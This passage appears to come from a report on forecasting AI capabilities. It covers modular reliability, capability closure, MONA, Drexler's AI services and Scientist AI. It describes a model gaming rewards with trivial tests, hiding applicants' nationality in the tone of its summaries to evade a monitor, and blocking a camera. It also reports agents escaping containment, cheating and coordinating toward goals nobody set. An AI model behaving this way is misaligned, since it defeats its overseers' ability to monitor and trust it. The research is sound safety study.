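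Repeating the problem adds no layers either, but it gives the model more positions at which to work in parallel. Meaningless text can have the same effect. On the competition problems, counting from 1 to 300 before answering raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. He and colleagues proved that filler text cannot lift a model above the best accuracy any shallow circuit could reach on the task. The gain is compatible with this proof because nobody knows what that accuracy is for competition maths. On the arithmetic problems, however, filler reduced Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%.

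Readable tokens can also become hard to understand. Sheffield and colleagues count a chain of thought as readable even if reinforcement learning has garbled it, because otherwise no one could calculate the depth before training. A developer can therefore calculate a depth of 5,160 from the architecture alone. But the developer has to test each new model to find out how hard a problem it can solve within that depth, and whether people can still follow what it writes.

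## Building from modules and forecasting the whole from the parts

A limit on depth applies to a single model, but many deployed systems connect several models with tools and checks. In modular design, the designer gives each part a separate job, tests it alone, and uses the results to calculate how often the whole system will succeed and what it could do, including things nobody intended.

### How often the whole succeeds

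Suppose an insurer processes claims with 20 modules in a row, each of which handles 98% of claims correctly. If one error spoils the result and errors are independent, the whole succeeds with probability

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

To reach 98% overall, each module would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

Errors are rarely independent, especially when the modules are copies of one model and tend to fail on the same claims. If a system has 20 modules that must all succeed, and each fails on the same 2% of claims, the system succeeds 98% of the time. If no two modules fail on the same claim, the failures add up to 40% and the system succeeds 60% of the time. A designer who doesn't know how the errors are correlated can therefore forecast only that the success rate will be between 60% and 98%.

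Even that range assumes that each module's 98% was measured on the inputs it receives inside the system. A module may do well on clean documents and worse on another module's summaries. The exact formula uses conditional probabilities:

P(all succeed) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

where sᵢ means that module i succeeds. Tests on separate modules don't supply the later terms.

Checks and retries change the result much more. The table assumes a checker that examines each module's output, catches 90% of errors, never rejects a correct answer, and allows one retry.

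| Arrangement | One module ends up right | All 20 end up right |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 98% | 67% |
| Retry succeeds 98% of the time | 99.8% | 95% |
| Retry succeeds half the time | 98.9% | 80% |
| Retry always repeats the error | 98% | 67% |

Correlated errors help a chain without checks but harm one with them. A model that misread a claim once will probably misread it again, and a checker built from the same model may miss the error. A checker written in ordinary code can avoid this problem where the correct form of an answer is known. Nowaczyk argues that reliability depends mainly on architecture, since separate modules confine faults and let engineers strengthen a checker without disturbing the planner. The argument is conceptual and isn't supported by measurements.

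### Predicting a team of agents from its structure

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how well such forecasts work for groups of language-model agents. They ran 260 configurations, combining nine models, six sets of tasks and five arrangements, with the same prompts, tools and computation budget throughout. The arrangements were:

- a single agent
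- independent agents, whose outputs the software joins without checking
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator assigns the work and checks it
- a decentralised team, whose members debate until they agree
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and direct messages between workers.

On average, using a team lowered performance by 0.3%, but the effect varied greatly by task. On financial analysis, a centralised team raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, since agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel. On PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks in the game Minecraft, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, the best team 34.6% and the independent agents 17.0%. A single agent could craft an item in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. The centralised team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents and used up its budget on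 messages about a job that needed only one agent.

Kim and colleagues then fitted an equation that predicts success from the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and measures of coordination such as message traffic. They repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the configurations and tested it on the rest. It explained about 37% of the variation in the held-out results (R² = 0.373). An equation with only capability, number of tools and number of agents reached 0.360, so including the single agent's score and the coordination measures improved the predictions very little.

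The equation was better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It identified the best of the five for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% by chance and 54% for equations based only on capability. But those configurations came from the same six sets of tasks as the fitting data, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that success rates on a new kind of task are hard to predict. They also tested the equation on web research with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. For all three, it ranked the hybrid first and predicted 56% success. The hybrids scored 39%, 44% and 40%, and a centralised or decentralised team did better each time. Today's models are stronger still, so applying the equation to them would mean extrapolating further.

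Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on records of each run, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They are not multipliers for the failure rate, which was 63.0% for independent agents and 53.4% for single agents, a ratio of about 1.2.

Some failures also cannot appear when a module is tested alone. Agents misread each other's messages or disagreed about who was doing what at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrids. Good modules may also work badly together. In a preliminary test on web research, a centralised team made entirely of GPT-5 scored 34% and one made entirely of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37%. When Gemini directed GPT-5 workers, the team scored 17%, which nobody could have calculated from the two models' scores.

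The best team size also varies. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight, though token use does not measure success. In Kim and colleagues' tests, success peaked at seven agents for Gemini 2.0 Flash and at fewer for a decentralised team of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What the whole can reach

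A forecast of reliability concerns a task that the designer intended. Someone responsible for safety also wants to know which other things the combined system could do. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a way to calculate this. The designer lists the system's abilities and a set of rules. Each rule has one or more inputs and produces one or more new abilities, but only when all its inputs are present. Starting from a set of abilities A, software repeats one step:

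C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ plus everything produced by rules whose inputs are all in Cᵢ

The process stops when a round adds nothing. The final set is the capability closure of A, written cl(A), and contains everything the system can reach under the rules.

Suppose a company has a support assistant that can read customer records but cannot contact outsiders, and a mail assistant that can email outsiders but cannot see any records. The company wants to prevent leaks, and the only rule is

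{read customer records, send outside email} → {leak records}

The closure of the support assistant's abilities is {read customer records}, and the closure of the mail assistant's abilities is {send outside email}, so neither contains a leak. If the company combines the two assistants into one system, that system has both of the rule's inputs, so the rule applies and the closure contains the leak.

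The software has to repeat the step to handle more realistic cases. Suppose the assistants remain separate but share a folder that the support assistant can write to and the mail assistant can read.

1. In the first round, reading records and writing to the folder together make it possible to place records in the folder.
2. In the second, records in the folder and the mail assistant's access to it together make it possible for that assistant to read the records.
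3. In the third, the mail assistant's access to the records and its ability to email outsiders together make a leak possible.

A reviewer who checked each assistant separately would approve both, and one who looked only for forbidden pairs of abilities could miss a leak that takes three rounds to appear.

A set of abilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Spera states as a general theorem that two sets A and B can both be safe while their union A ∪ B is not. The example with two assistants and one rule proves it. The failure needs a rule with at least two inputs, because if every rule had only one, anything reachable from the union would already be reachable from A or B alone. Removing abilities from a safe set always leaves it safe.

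The theorem is very simple, and Spera calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal". Spera also acknowledges that logicians already knew the underlying fact and that security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and has a provisional patent filing on the method. None of this affects the proof, which anyone can check by hand. In practice, the theorem means that approving every module separately doesn't amount to approving the system.

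### The cost of checking combinations

Computing one closure takes a number of steps proportional to n + mk, where n is the number of abilities, m is the number of rules and k is the maximum number of inputs per rule. For 1,000 abilities and 5,000 rules with three inputs each, that is about 16,000 steps, few enough that a company can repeat the calculation whenever it adds a tool or connects another agent.

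Designers would also like to know the minimal unsafe sets, the unsafe combinations that become safe if any one ability is removed. With a complete list, they could check any new group of agents by looking for a listed combination among its abilities. Spera claims that even deciding whether one given set is minimal unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is likely to exist. This appears to be a mistake, because software can compute the closure of the set, then compute it again with each ability left out in turn. For a set of ten abilities, that takes eleven quick calculations.

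Finding all the minimal unsafe sets is the hard part, since there may be far too many to list. If a forbidden action needs 30 inputs, and each input has its own pair of tools, either of which can supply it, there are 2^30 minimal unsafe sets, or about a billion. The designer of a large system may have to check each combination when it is proposed.

### How common joint dependencies are, and who writes the rules

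Spera examined 900 records of software agents using multiple tools, from two public collections, to find out how often real tasks involve rules with several inputs. In 42.6% of the records (47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other), at least one step needed two or more earlier results together. Software identified many of these dependencies, and two people who labelled a sample by hand agreed well, but Spera has yet to report planned checks on two further collections. These figures show that joint dependencies are common in tasks that use several tools, but they don't measure how often such dependencies are dangerous.

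The calculation also assumes that someone knows the rules. An engineer can derive many of the rules for ordinary tools from their code and permissions, but nobody has a list of the rules for learned modules. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, solved puzzles about strings of bits, and no one would have written a rule saying it could. If a rule is missing, the closure comes out too small and the software reports that an unsafe system is safe. Spera leaves open how much data it would take to learn the rules reliably from records of past use.

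A cautious designer can avoid part of this problem by assuming the worst about each language model. In the shared-folder example, the designer would assume that the mail assistant can copy anything it reads into anything it writes. The rules about information then depend only on who can read and write what, which the code determines. The drawback is that the calculation will rule out many combinations that a well-behaved model would never misuse. This approach also doesn't predict skills, such as whether two models could jointly plan a cyberattack that neither could plan alone.

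Closure also treats an ability as either present or absent, while a real module might succeed one time in a hundred. Abilities can only add to what the system can reach, so closure can't directly represent a module that blocks something, such as a filter that inspects outgoing email. The designer has to decide whether to trust the filter and write the rules accordingly.

### Training that keeps the modules separate

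Both forecasts depend on each module continuing to do its intended job, but training can change what a module does. MuZero, a program that learned chess and Go, has one network that represents the current position, a second that updates this representation after a move, and a third that evaluates it. Although these look like separate modules, with a model of the game among them, the developers trained all three together to win. The second network therefore need not describe the game in a way a person would recognise, and testing it alone would reveal little about the program.

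In *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research organisation that builds tools for reasoning, Stuhlmüller and Byun distinguish supervising outcomes, where training rewards whatever produces good final results, from supervising process, where people judge whether each step is the right thing to do. They use the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it, though nobody had launched one like it before.

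Process supervision needs a way to divide long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this factored cognition. For example, to help someone decide whether to take iron supplements, a system might clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each paper studied similar people and used a randomised trial, discard the weak ones, and summarise the rest. A developer can train a module for each step on human examples or feedback. The system can also divide the tasks itself, since dividing a task is another short task.

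This helps prediction because a module's test results remain relevant after it joins the system. If the paper-checking module wrongly accepts 3% of weak trials, its training does not push it to accept more of them when this would make the final summary more popular. It also allows forecasts for tasks whose outcomes take decades to arrive, provided that good steps add up to a good answer. That is a large assumption, and the PlanCraft results show that performance on some tasks gets worse when a designer divides them.

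Developers also face constant pressure to stop keeping the modules separate. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training all the parts together could almost always improve any single measure of performance, and that jointly trained systems had already replaced more structured ones in vision and language. Each round of joint training changes what the modules do, so the earlier tests no longer apply. Stuhlmüller and Byun place Eric Drexler's AI services between the two approaches, because each service has a defined role but its developer may train it on outcomes.

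Early evidence for marking each step of a solution came from mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a model trained on these marks judged solutions much more reliably, but it was unknown whether this would hold in other subjects.

### MONA: rewarding each step for how promising it looks

Marking each step is not enough if training also rewards a step for what happens later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training favours the action aᵢ that leads to the largest total

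rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where rᵢ is the reward at step i and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. An early step that scores badly can still pay off if it makes a later evaluation easier to fool. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed removing the later terms. Under their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, training favours the action that maximises

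rᵢ + Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is an overseer's judgement, made without seeing what happens next, of how useful the action will be. The system can still learn long plans, but only through steps that looked promising to the overseer. *Thoughts on process based supervision* treats MONA as a newer name for process supervision, though Farquhar and colleagues stress that step-by-step rewards fail when ordinary reinforcement learning also passes later rewards back.

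The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments, two of them with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests were rewarded for being correct, whether or not they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a function that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on tests it had not written.

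The loan experiment is especially useful for thinking about modules. The model first summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most

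0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that exceeded this limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to infer the decision from the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

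In this experiment, the designers could calculate before training the highest score possible without passing forbidden information between the steps, so a higher score showed that such information was getting through. Few real tasks have a limit that is so clear. But the experiment shows that free text between two modules can carry information that a monitor misses, and that training both steps on the final result teaches the model to use the text this way.

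In the third experiment, a simple agent in a small grid had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in, so an agent could score twice by first covering the camera's view with the other block. Agents did this more often when training counted rewards over more steps, but agents trained with MONA did not do it. Heath (2026) confirmed this contrast from the published data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, finding 91.5% reward hacking with ordinary reinforcement learning and none with MONA.

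MONA stops working if the approval depends on outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision, then used the score of that decision as the approval. The model being trained again learned to signal nationality through tone, this time to the fixed copy.

### What MONA allows a developer to forecast

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive, at any step, to influence later states or rewards. This is mainly evidence about propensity, because the model may still know how to hide a message in a summary, and someone could bring out that ability with different training. The proof also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A model can take the first step of a reward hack because that step happens to look good, or cheat within a single step, for example by writing code that returns the expected test answers.

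The method also supports two forecasts of performance, both of which assume perfect optimisation. If the approval reflects the results an expert would expect to achieve after each action, the trained system will earn at least as much reward as that expert. Training is also unlikely to produce strategies whose point the overseer cannot see. This second property can rule out good strategies. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant, and MONA would probably not have taught it that move. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

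The results then depend on the overseer. In small pilot tests, Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the grid experiment with learned ones. With the best learned overseer, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time.

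## Comprehensive AI services and related structured designs

Designers can also apply modularity to AI as a whole, replacing one general system with many limited ones. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) calls this arrangement comprehensive AI services (CAIS). At the time, many safety researchers pictured advanced AI as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single system that would improve itself until it far surpassed people and would pursue goals in the wider world. Drexler argued that people could get everything useful such an agent might offer without building one.

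### Bounded services

A service performs a task for a client, which may be a person or another program. The services Drexler describes typically "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His main example is machine translation. A translation system takes in text, returns text and stops. It may need to know some chemistry, history and psychology to translate well, so CAIS allows a system to have broad knowledge as long as its task is narrow. That knowledge still matters to a forecaster, because anyone who obtains the model could use it for other tasks.

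Drexler also separates learning from performance. People learn by doing, but a developer can train a model, freeze it and then release it, so tests of that version stay relevant while it is in use. The developer can also pool the experience of every copy to train the next version. With N copies, gathering a given amount of experience takes 1/N of the time, and each copy's share of the training cost is 1/N. If the developer corrects each new error promptly, the chance that a particular copy encounters it is at most about 1/N, or 0.001% in a fleet of 100,000 cars. But each correction creates a new version that needs its own tests.

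### General intelligence as a growing collection

For Drexler, general intelligence is the ability to develop new abilities. A collection of services has this ability if one of them develops new services, even if no single system can do everything. He pictures tasks as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region, like a tile on a floor. Software could represent a task and a service as lists of numbers, t and s, and measure how well they match by their cosine similarity:

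sim(t, s) = (t · s) / (‖t‖ ‖s‖)

This is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs. Online shops already used similar searches to match customers with products. A request could go through up to three stages:

1. Software looks for an existing service close to the task.
2. If there is none, a service that trains models adapts an old one or builds a new one, which takes longer and needs data.
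3. If that fails, AI research services search for new architectures, training methods and data.

The second and third stages make it impossible to bound the whole collection in the way its members are bounded. Drexler intended the "comprehensive" in CAIS to mean the same as the "general" in AGI. A service that can develop almost any other service brings almost every ability into the collection's capability closure. To bound the whole collection, a designer therefore has to restrict that service, for example by requiring a person to approve each addition.

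### Automated research and development

Drexler expected automated research to drive AI progress. He reasoned that if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can gradually automate the tasks that make up AI research. These include designing chips, creating benchmarks and searching for better training algorithms, and none requires a system that can do everything. AI technology could therefore improve faster and faster while each released system stayed fixed and did one job.

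In Drexler's comprehensive AI services model, agents are one product among many. A client might request an agent that drives a car, but the research process wouldn't need a general agent to build it. Drexler thought people would guide the development of applications, but that basic research could run quickly with little human involvement because its results don't directly affect the world. The list of available services could grow faster than anyone could test their combinations, which would make the system's capabilities harder to forecast.

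### What CAIS implies about capabilities

Several passages in Drexler's report are relevant to predicting capabilities. In one, he argues that information missing from everything a system receives, in both training and use, will also be missing from its outputs. Inference can fill some gaps, but nobody could reconstruct a Wikipedia article from physics data that contained no language. The same limit applies to connected systems, because a component cannot pass on information it never had. The experiments on filtering training data support this argument. They also show why the condition about use matters, because the filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included the right abstract.

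Another argument, about optimisation, is weaker. A racing car cannot carry a load of passengers, and a bus will never set a speed record. Drexler argued that strong optimisation for a bounded task would similarly strip an AI system of abilities it didn't need, provided that training put a price on computation. Suppose training minimises

E + λK

where E is the system's error on its task, K is its computational cost and λ is the price of that cost. Removing an ability is worthwhile if λ times the saving in K exceeds the resulting increase in E. An ability that uses separate machinery should disappear. But if it shares most of its machinery with the task, removing it saves almost nothing, so it may survive.

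Drexler wrote that abilities far from a system's task would be "reliably absent". Evo 2, the DNA model that solved puzzles about bit strings, is a counterexample. Its developers had not intended that ability, which probably emerged along with the ability to find patterns in genomes. The finding that networks use the same parts for several skills is further evidence against Drexler's claim. A designer can treat an off-task ability as unlikely, but needs to test for it before concluding that it is absent.

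Drexler also suggested giving a system an outside tool for part of its job. A system under pressure to save computation would then have little need to develop that ability internally, and software could log every use of the tool. A monitor could notice if a service for organising food production began requesting help with neurotoxins, even without understanding how the service works internally. Logging would not reveal the use of abilities that the system already had.

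Drexler's last argument relies on experience. Small aircraft crashed before large ones did, and AI systems classified handwritten digits before they guided cars. He expected surprising abilities to appear in mild forms first, giving developers some warning. This is a forecast from past patterns, so it doesn't provide a bound.

### Forecasts and advice

Drexler acknowledged that CAIS is partly a description and partly a recommendation. He predicted that developers would keep automating research, combine specialised components and find little practical reason to build AGI agents. He recommended that they follow this path deliberately, giving systems bounded tasks, testing components separately, penalising off-task effects and having independent systems criticise each other's proposals.

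Drexler considered it fortunate that his advice matched his forecast, because developers adopt safety measures more readily when these fit what they already want to do. That advantage depends on the forecast being right. If general agents turn out to be cheaper or more useful than collections of services, developers can still follow the advice, but they would have to give up some savings or usefulness.

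### Language models and the open agency model

Drexler reviewed these ideas in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be harder to build than a collection of services. General agents might also be easier to build than he had thought, since a language model can readily act as one. But he maintained that general models could fill focused roles and made specialisation easier, because developers could adapt them with prompts and further training.

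The open agency model applies this idea to large projects. Drexler proposed that separate systems should suggest, evaluate and carry out plans, with people making the important choices. He had in mind projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, but noted that the same pattern suits travel planning. With invented figures, it could work as follows:

1. A traveller asks several models for plans for a four-day trip to Lisbon costing at most €1,000.
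2. Other models compare the plans and look for mistakes, such as a missed connection.
3. The traveller chooses a plan.
4. One agent books the flight, with a limit of €300, and another books the hotel, with a limit of €500.
5. Monitoring software compares the bookings with the plan, and the traveller revises whatever remains.

The payment limits prevent the agents from spending more than €800, however capable the planning models are. Drexler stressed that open agency divides up roles and not competence, so a very capable general model could fill any or all of them. Separating the roles therefore doesn't limit what each model could do if someone gave it different tools.

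The evaluators help only if they detect different problems. If each of five evaluators independently has a 50% chance of detecting a misleading plan, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, that chance could remain 50%. Drexler argued in 2019 that collusion among AI systems would be difficult if the systems were numerous, had different training and information, and kept no memory between tasks. He later added that developers could diversify language models through training and prompts. Changing only the prompts may add little diversity, though, because the weights remain the same.

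Drexler expected plans to be readable, because other components have to act on them and evaluators can reject poorly explained plans. But planners and evaluators trained together on results might develop hidden signals, just as one model conveyed applicants' nationality through the tone of its loan summaries.

Drexler also argued that people could easily change an open agency's goals, because the goals are given as prompts. But many systems with separate parts, including corporations and totalitarian governments, are hard to redirect. Whether an open agency would be easier to redirect depends on who can edit its prompts and stop its agents, and the designer has to specify this.

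### Drexler's later writing

Drexler's follow-up, *Role Architectures*, recommends episodic tasks, which have a definite start and end, to keep language models focused and predictable. His more recent essays focus on how people think about AI. The outline of his series *AI Prospects*, updated in June 2025, recasts AGI as a set of capabilities that people can extend. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) argues that people's intuitions about intelligence come from biological evolution, which did not produce AI. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on 27 articles written over two years, describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity". Drexler wrote that people could steer even superintelligent capabilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas.

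In the discussion of *How and Why to Read Drexler on AI*, one reader objected that this slogan was unclear and didn't support the claim that superintelligent AI needn't take the form of agents. A working paper, *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), argues against that claim. It describes agency as a core element of how AI systems can become more intelligent, because solving a problem requires finding and starting the plans and sub-goals that lead to a result. It also treats agency as a distinctive source of risk.

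Drexler can accept that problem-solving requires plans and sub-goals, since his planning services produce both. The disagreement is over whether a system must also act on its plans and learn from the results to become good at planning. If it must, separating planners from the agents that carry out their plans would reduce capability somewhat. Drexler's answer is to pool experience, so that planners can learn from actions that other systems took.

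### Cognitive emulation

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, proposed cognitive emulation, or CoEm, in February 2023. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) gives the goal as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". An aligned AGI would need the right goals in every situation, whereas a boundable system would only need to stay within limits that its designers knew in advance. Conjecture considered boundability a far simpler goal and a useful step towards full alignment.

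Conjecture proposed building systems that reason in steps people can follow. It contrasted this with training a powerful system end to end, which it called "Magical" because that method produces abilities without explaining them. If a system solves problems the way a person does, people can use what they know about human abilities to judge what it could and couldn't do.

Conjecture said it would share few technical details because most other developers were racing to build the most powerful and general systems they could. Outsiders therefore could not check how the company would keep a system's reasoning human-like or how it would derive a limit on the system's capabilities from that. They would need to know, for example, what prevents a component from using a shortcut that no person would use. They would also need to know what happens when a computer repeats a human-like step a million times,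 since a machine that performs a million lines of arithmetic an hour has abilities that no person has, even if a person can check any one line.

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, a later web page, offers a more concrete plan. Developers would train language models for specific, predictable tasks, build systems from components and use language models sparingly. They would start with "reliable AI macros" that automate real workflows, then use these to automate harder ones. The plan resembles CAIS but puts more emphasis on keeping the learned parts small. It is unclear whether Conjecture ever built a system whose limits it had derived in advance.

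Commenters on the original proposal, *Cognitive Emulation*, disagreed about its value. One said it was completely disconnected from other safety research and would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another thought it was good to have a proposal that was "really different from other approaches" and not obviously bad, since nobody knew how to align AI.

### Do services combine into an agent?

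Early respondents to CAIS, including the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo and the blogger Scott Alexander, questioned whether services would stay separate. Suppose a scaffold repeatedly calls a planning service, then one that acts, then one that evaluates the result. Each call ends after a minute, but ten thousand in a row would run for about a week. The combined system is an agent because it chooses actions over many steps to bring about an outcome.

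Drexler had already argued in the 2019 report that a group of systems doesn't have to behave like one agent, even if every member is rational. Members can have opposed tasks, such as proposing and criticising, and a client can consult one about another's work. Treating them as one agent ignores these options. He also pointed out that a fixed function, such as a translator, cannot negotiate or adapt its behaviour to suit another system's purpose.

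That shows only that services need not form an agent. Drexler acknowledged that they could, that no sharp line separates agents from other systems, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour needed more study. Limits on each service don't limit the whole system unless something also limits the number of calls, as the invoice clerk's scaffold did. Even then, safe services can combine into an unsafe system, so the designer still has to check what they can do together.

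### Can assembled parts compete with end-to-end training?

In end-to-end training, the developer trains a whole system on its final results and doesn't specify what each part should do. Drexler accepted that this worked for individual tasks, but doubted that it could produce a general system. He asked what inputs, outputs and objective could train one network to converse, drive and do AI research. He also thought separate components would generalise better. A model trained only on roads may rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, for instance, but a component that had learned about people in playgrounds would be able to predict what the child might do.

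Developers train a language model with one objective, predicting the next token, on text about almost every subject, so the model can learn about playgrounds and roads from the same training set. Later training improves it at particular kinds of work. A single network can therefore contain the system's knowledge of both children and traffic, and in that case a designer has no separate module to test for either.

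Assembled systems still have advantages on some tasks, such as the financial analysis in Kim and colleagues' experiments. But the teams that did well there consisted of copies of general models, so their success is better evidence for dividing up work than for building narrow specialists.

### Misuse

People can still use bounded services for harmful purposes. Drexler warned that advanced services could help criminals, disrupt societies and make addictive products more effective, and that people could use them to build the dangerous agents he hoped to avoid. He gave the example of a system with full internet access that is trained to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that a company's shares will fall, then crash a power grid to make this happen.

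Drexler's proposed remedies included using AI services for security and for predicting which actions people would disapprove of. These could help, but they don't make the collection's capabilities more predictable. An attacker can split a forbidden project into requests that each look harmless and send them to different providers. A provider that checks only the requests it receives may not detect the whole project. In 2023, he expected misaligned people to be the dominant threat, whether through irresponsibility, malice or a desire for power.

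### The 2019 forecasts in 2026

General models now run as agents, alone and in teams, so it is possible to assess much of what Drexler expected.

| Forecast in 2019 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI would automate AI research step by step, without a self-modifying agent | Largely correct: models write code, produce training data and judge other models' outputs |
| Developers would pool experience and release fixed versions | Largely correct |
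| AI would learn from text what people approve and disapprove of | Correct, though knowing this doesn't ensure good behaviour |
| Broad ability would come from combining narrow components | Mostly wrong: single models have broad ability, though products often add tools and other models |
| There would be little practical reason to build general agents | Wrong about general agents, but untested for the self-modifying kind |
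| Leaders would keep strategic decisions and delegate fast, tactical ones | Too early to judge |

Drexler's forecast about agents is the hardest to assess. The AGI agent he described would modify itself and pursue broad goals in the world. Today's agents usually have fixed weights, work on tasks a user sets, and run inside scaffolds that can limit their time and spending, so he could count each run as a bounded service. But he also argued that general ability would come from many differentiated systems, whereas a current agent may use the same weights to write software and analyse contracts.

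Drexler called the services model "extraordinarily flexible", but that flexibility makes it less useful as a forecast. If a general agent counts as a service whenever it has a task and a deadline, almost any commercial AI system fits the model. A deadline and a budget restrict how long such an agent runs and how much it spends, but they are little help in predicting which tasks it could complete in that time, because the AI model inside it is no narrower.

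## Non-agentic predictors: from tool AI to Scientist AI

A designer can build a system that only answers questions, instead of giving an agent a deadline and a budget. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied oracle AI, a very capable system that can act only by answering questions. In the same year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user.

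Oracles and tools still affect the world, because people act on their answers. If an oracle had goals, it could pursue them through its users. Even an oracle whose training rewarded only long-run accuracy might score higher by making the world easier to predict. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools economically.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a much more detailed design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, is now developing it. Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

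### Intelligence without goals

The 2025 proposal divides agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, and argues that a system needs all three to escape human control. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its developer gave one class twice the weight of another. Under the proposal, Scientist AI would have few affordances and no goals, but its intelligence would not be limited.

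Leaving out goals is hard because training can introduce them. A model that imitates human text may also imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning can also introduce goals, because it rewards outputs for their results.

Recent studies of reinforcement learning support the second concern. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. The versions came from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. This is direct evidence that such training can teach a model to please whoever scores it, though it comes from a single run.

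*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) develops a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, so adding more kinds of tasks might make the problem worse.

Incidents have also occurred outside controlled laboratory tests. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described agents that had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified.

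### Separating claims from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build the system, starting with its training data. Software first turns every source into statements that are either true or false. It marks each as a factual observation or as a communication act, meaning a record that someone said something. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that have been run, and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, with its source and date attached.

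If a newspaper writes that a bridge is safe, the dataset would contain "The Courier reported on 3 May 2026 that the bridge is safe", which is true whether or not the bridge is safe. The system would then have to estimate whether it is.

A language model trained on the newspaper learns to write what newspapers write. The Scientist AI predictor should instead treat the report as evidence. Suppose 90% of such bridges are safe. The newspaper often copies the council's press releases, so it would print this sentence about 95% of safe bridges and 60% of unsafe ones. The probability that the bridge is safe, given the report, is then

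(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.93

The report raises the estimate only from 90% to 93%.

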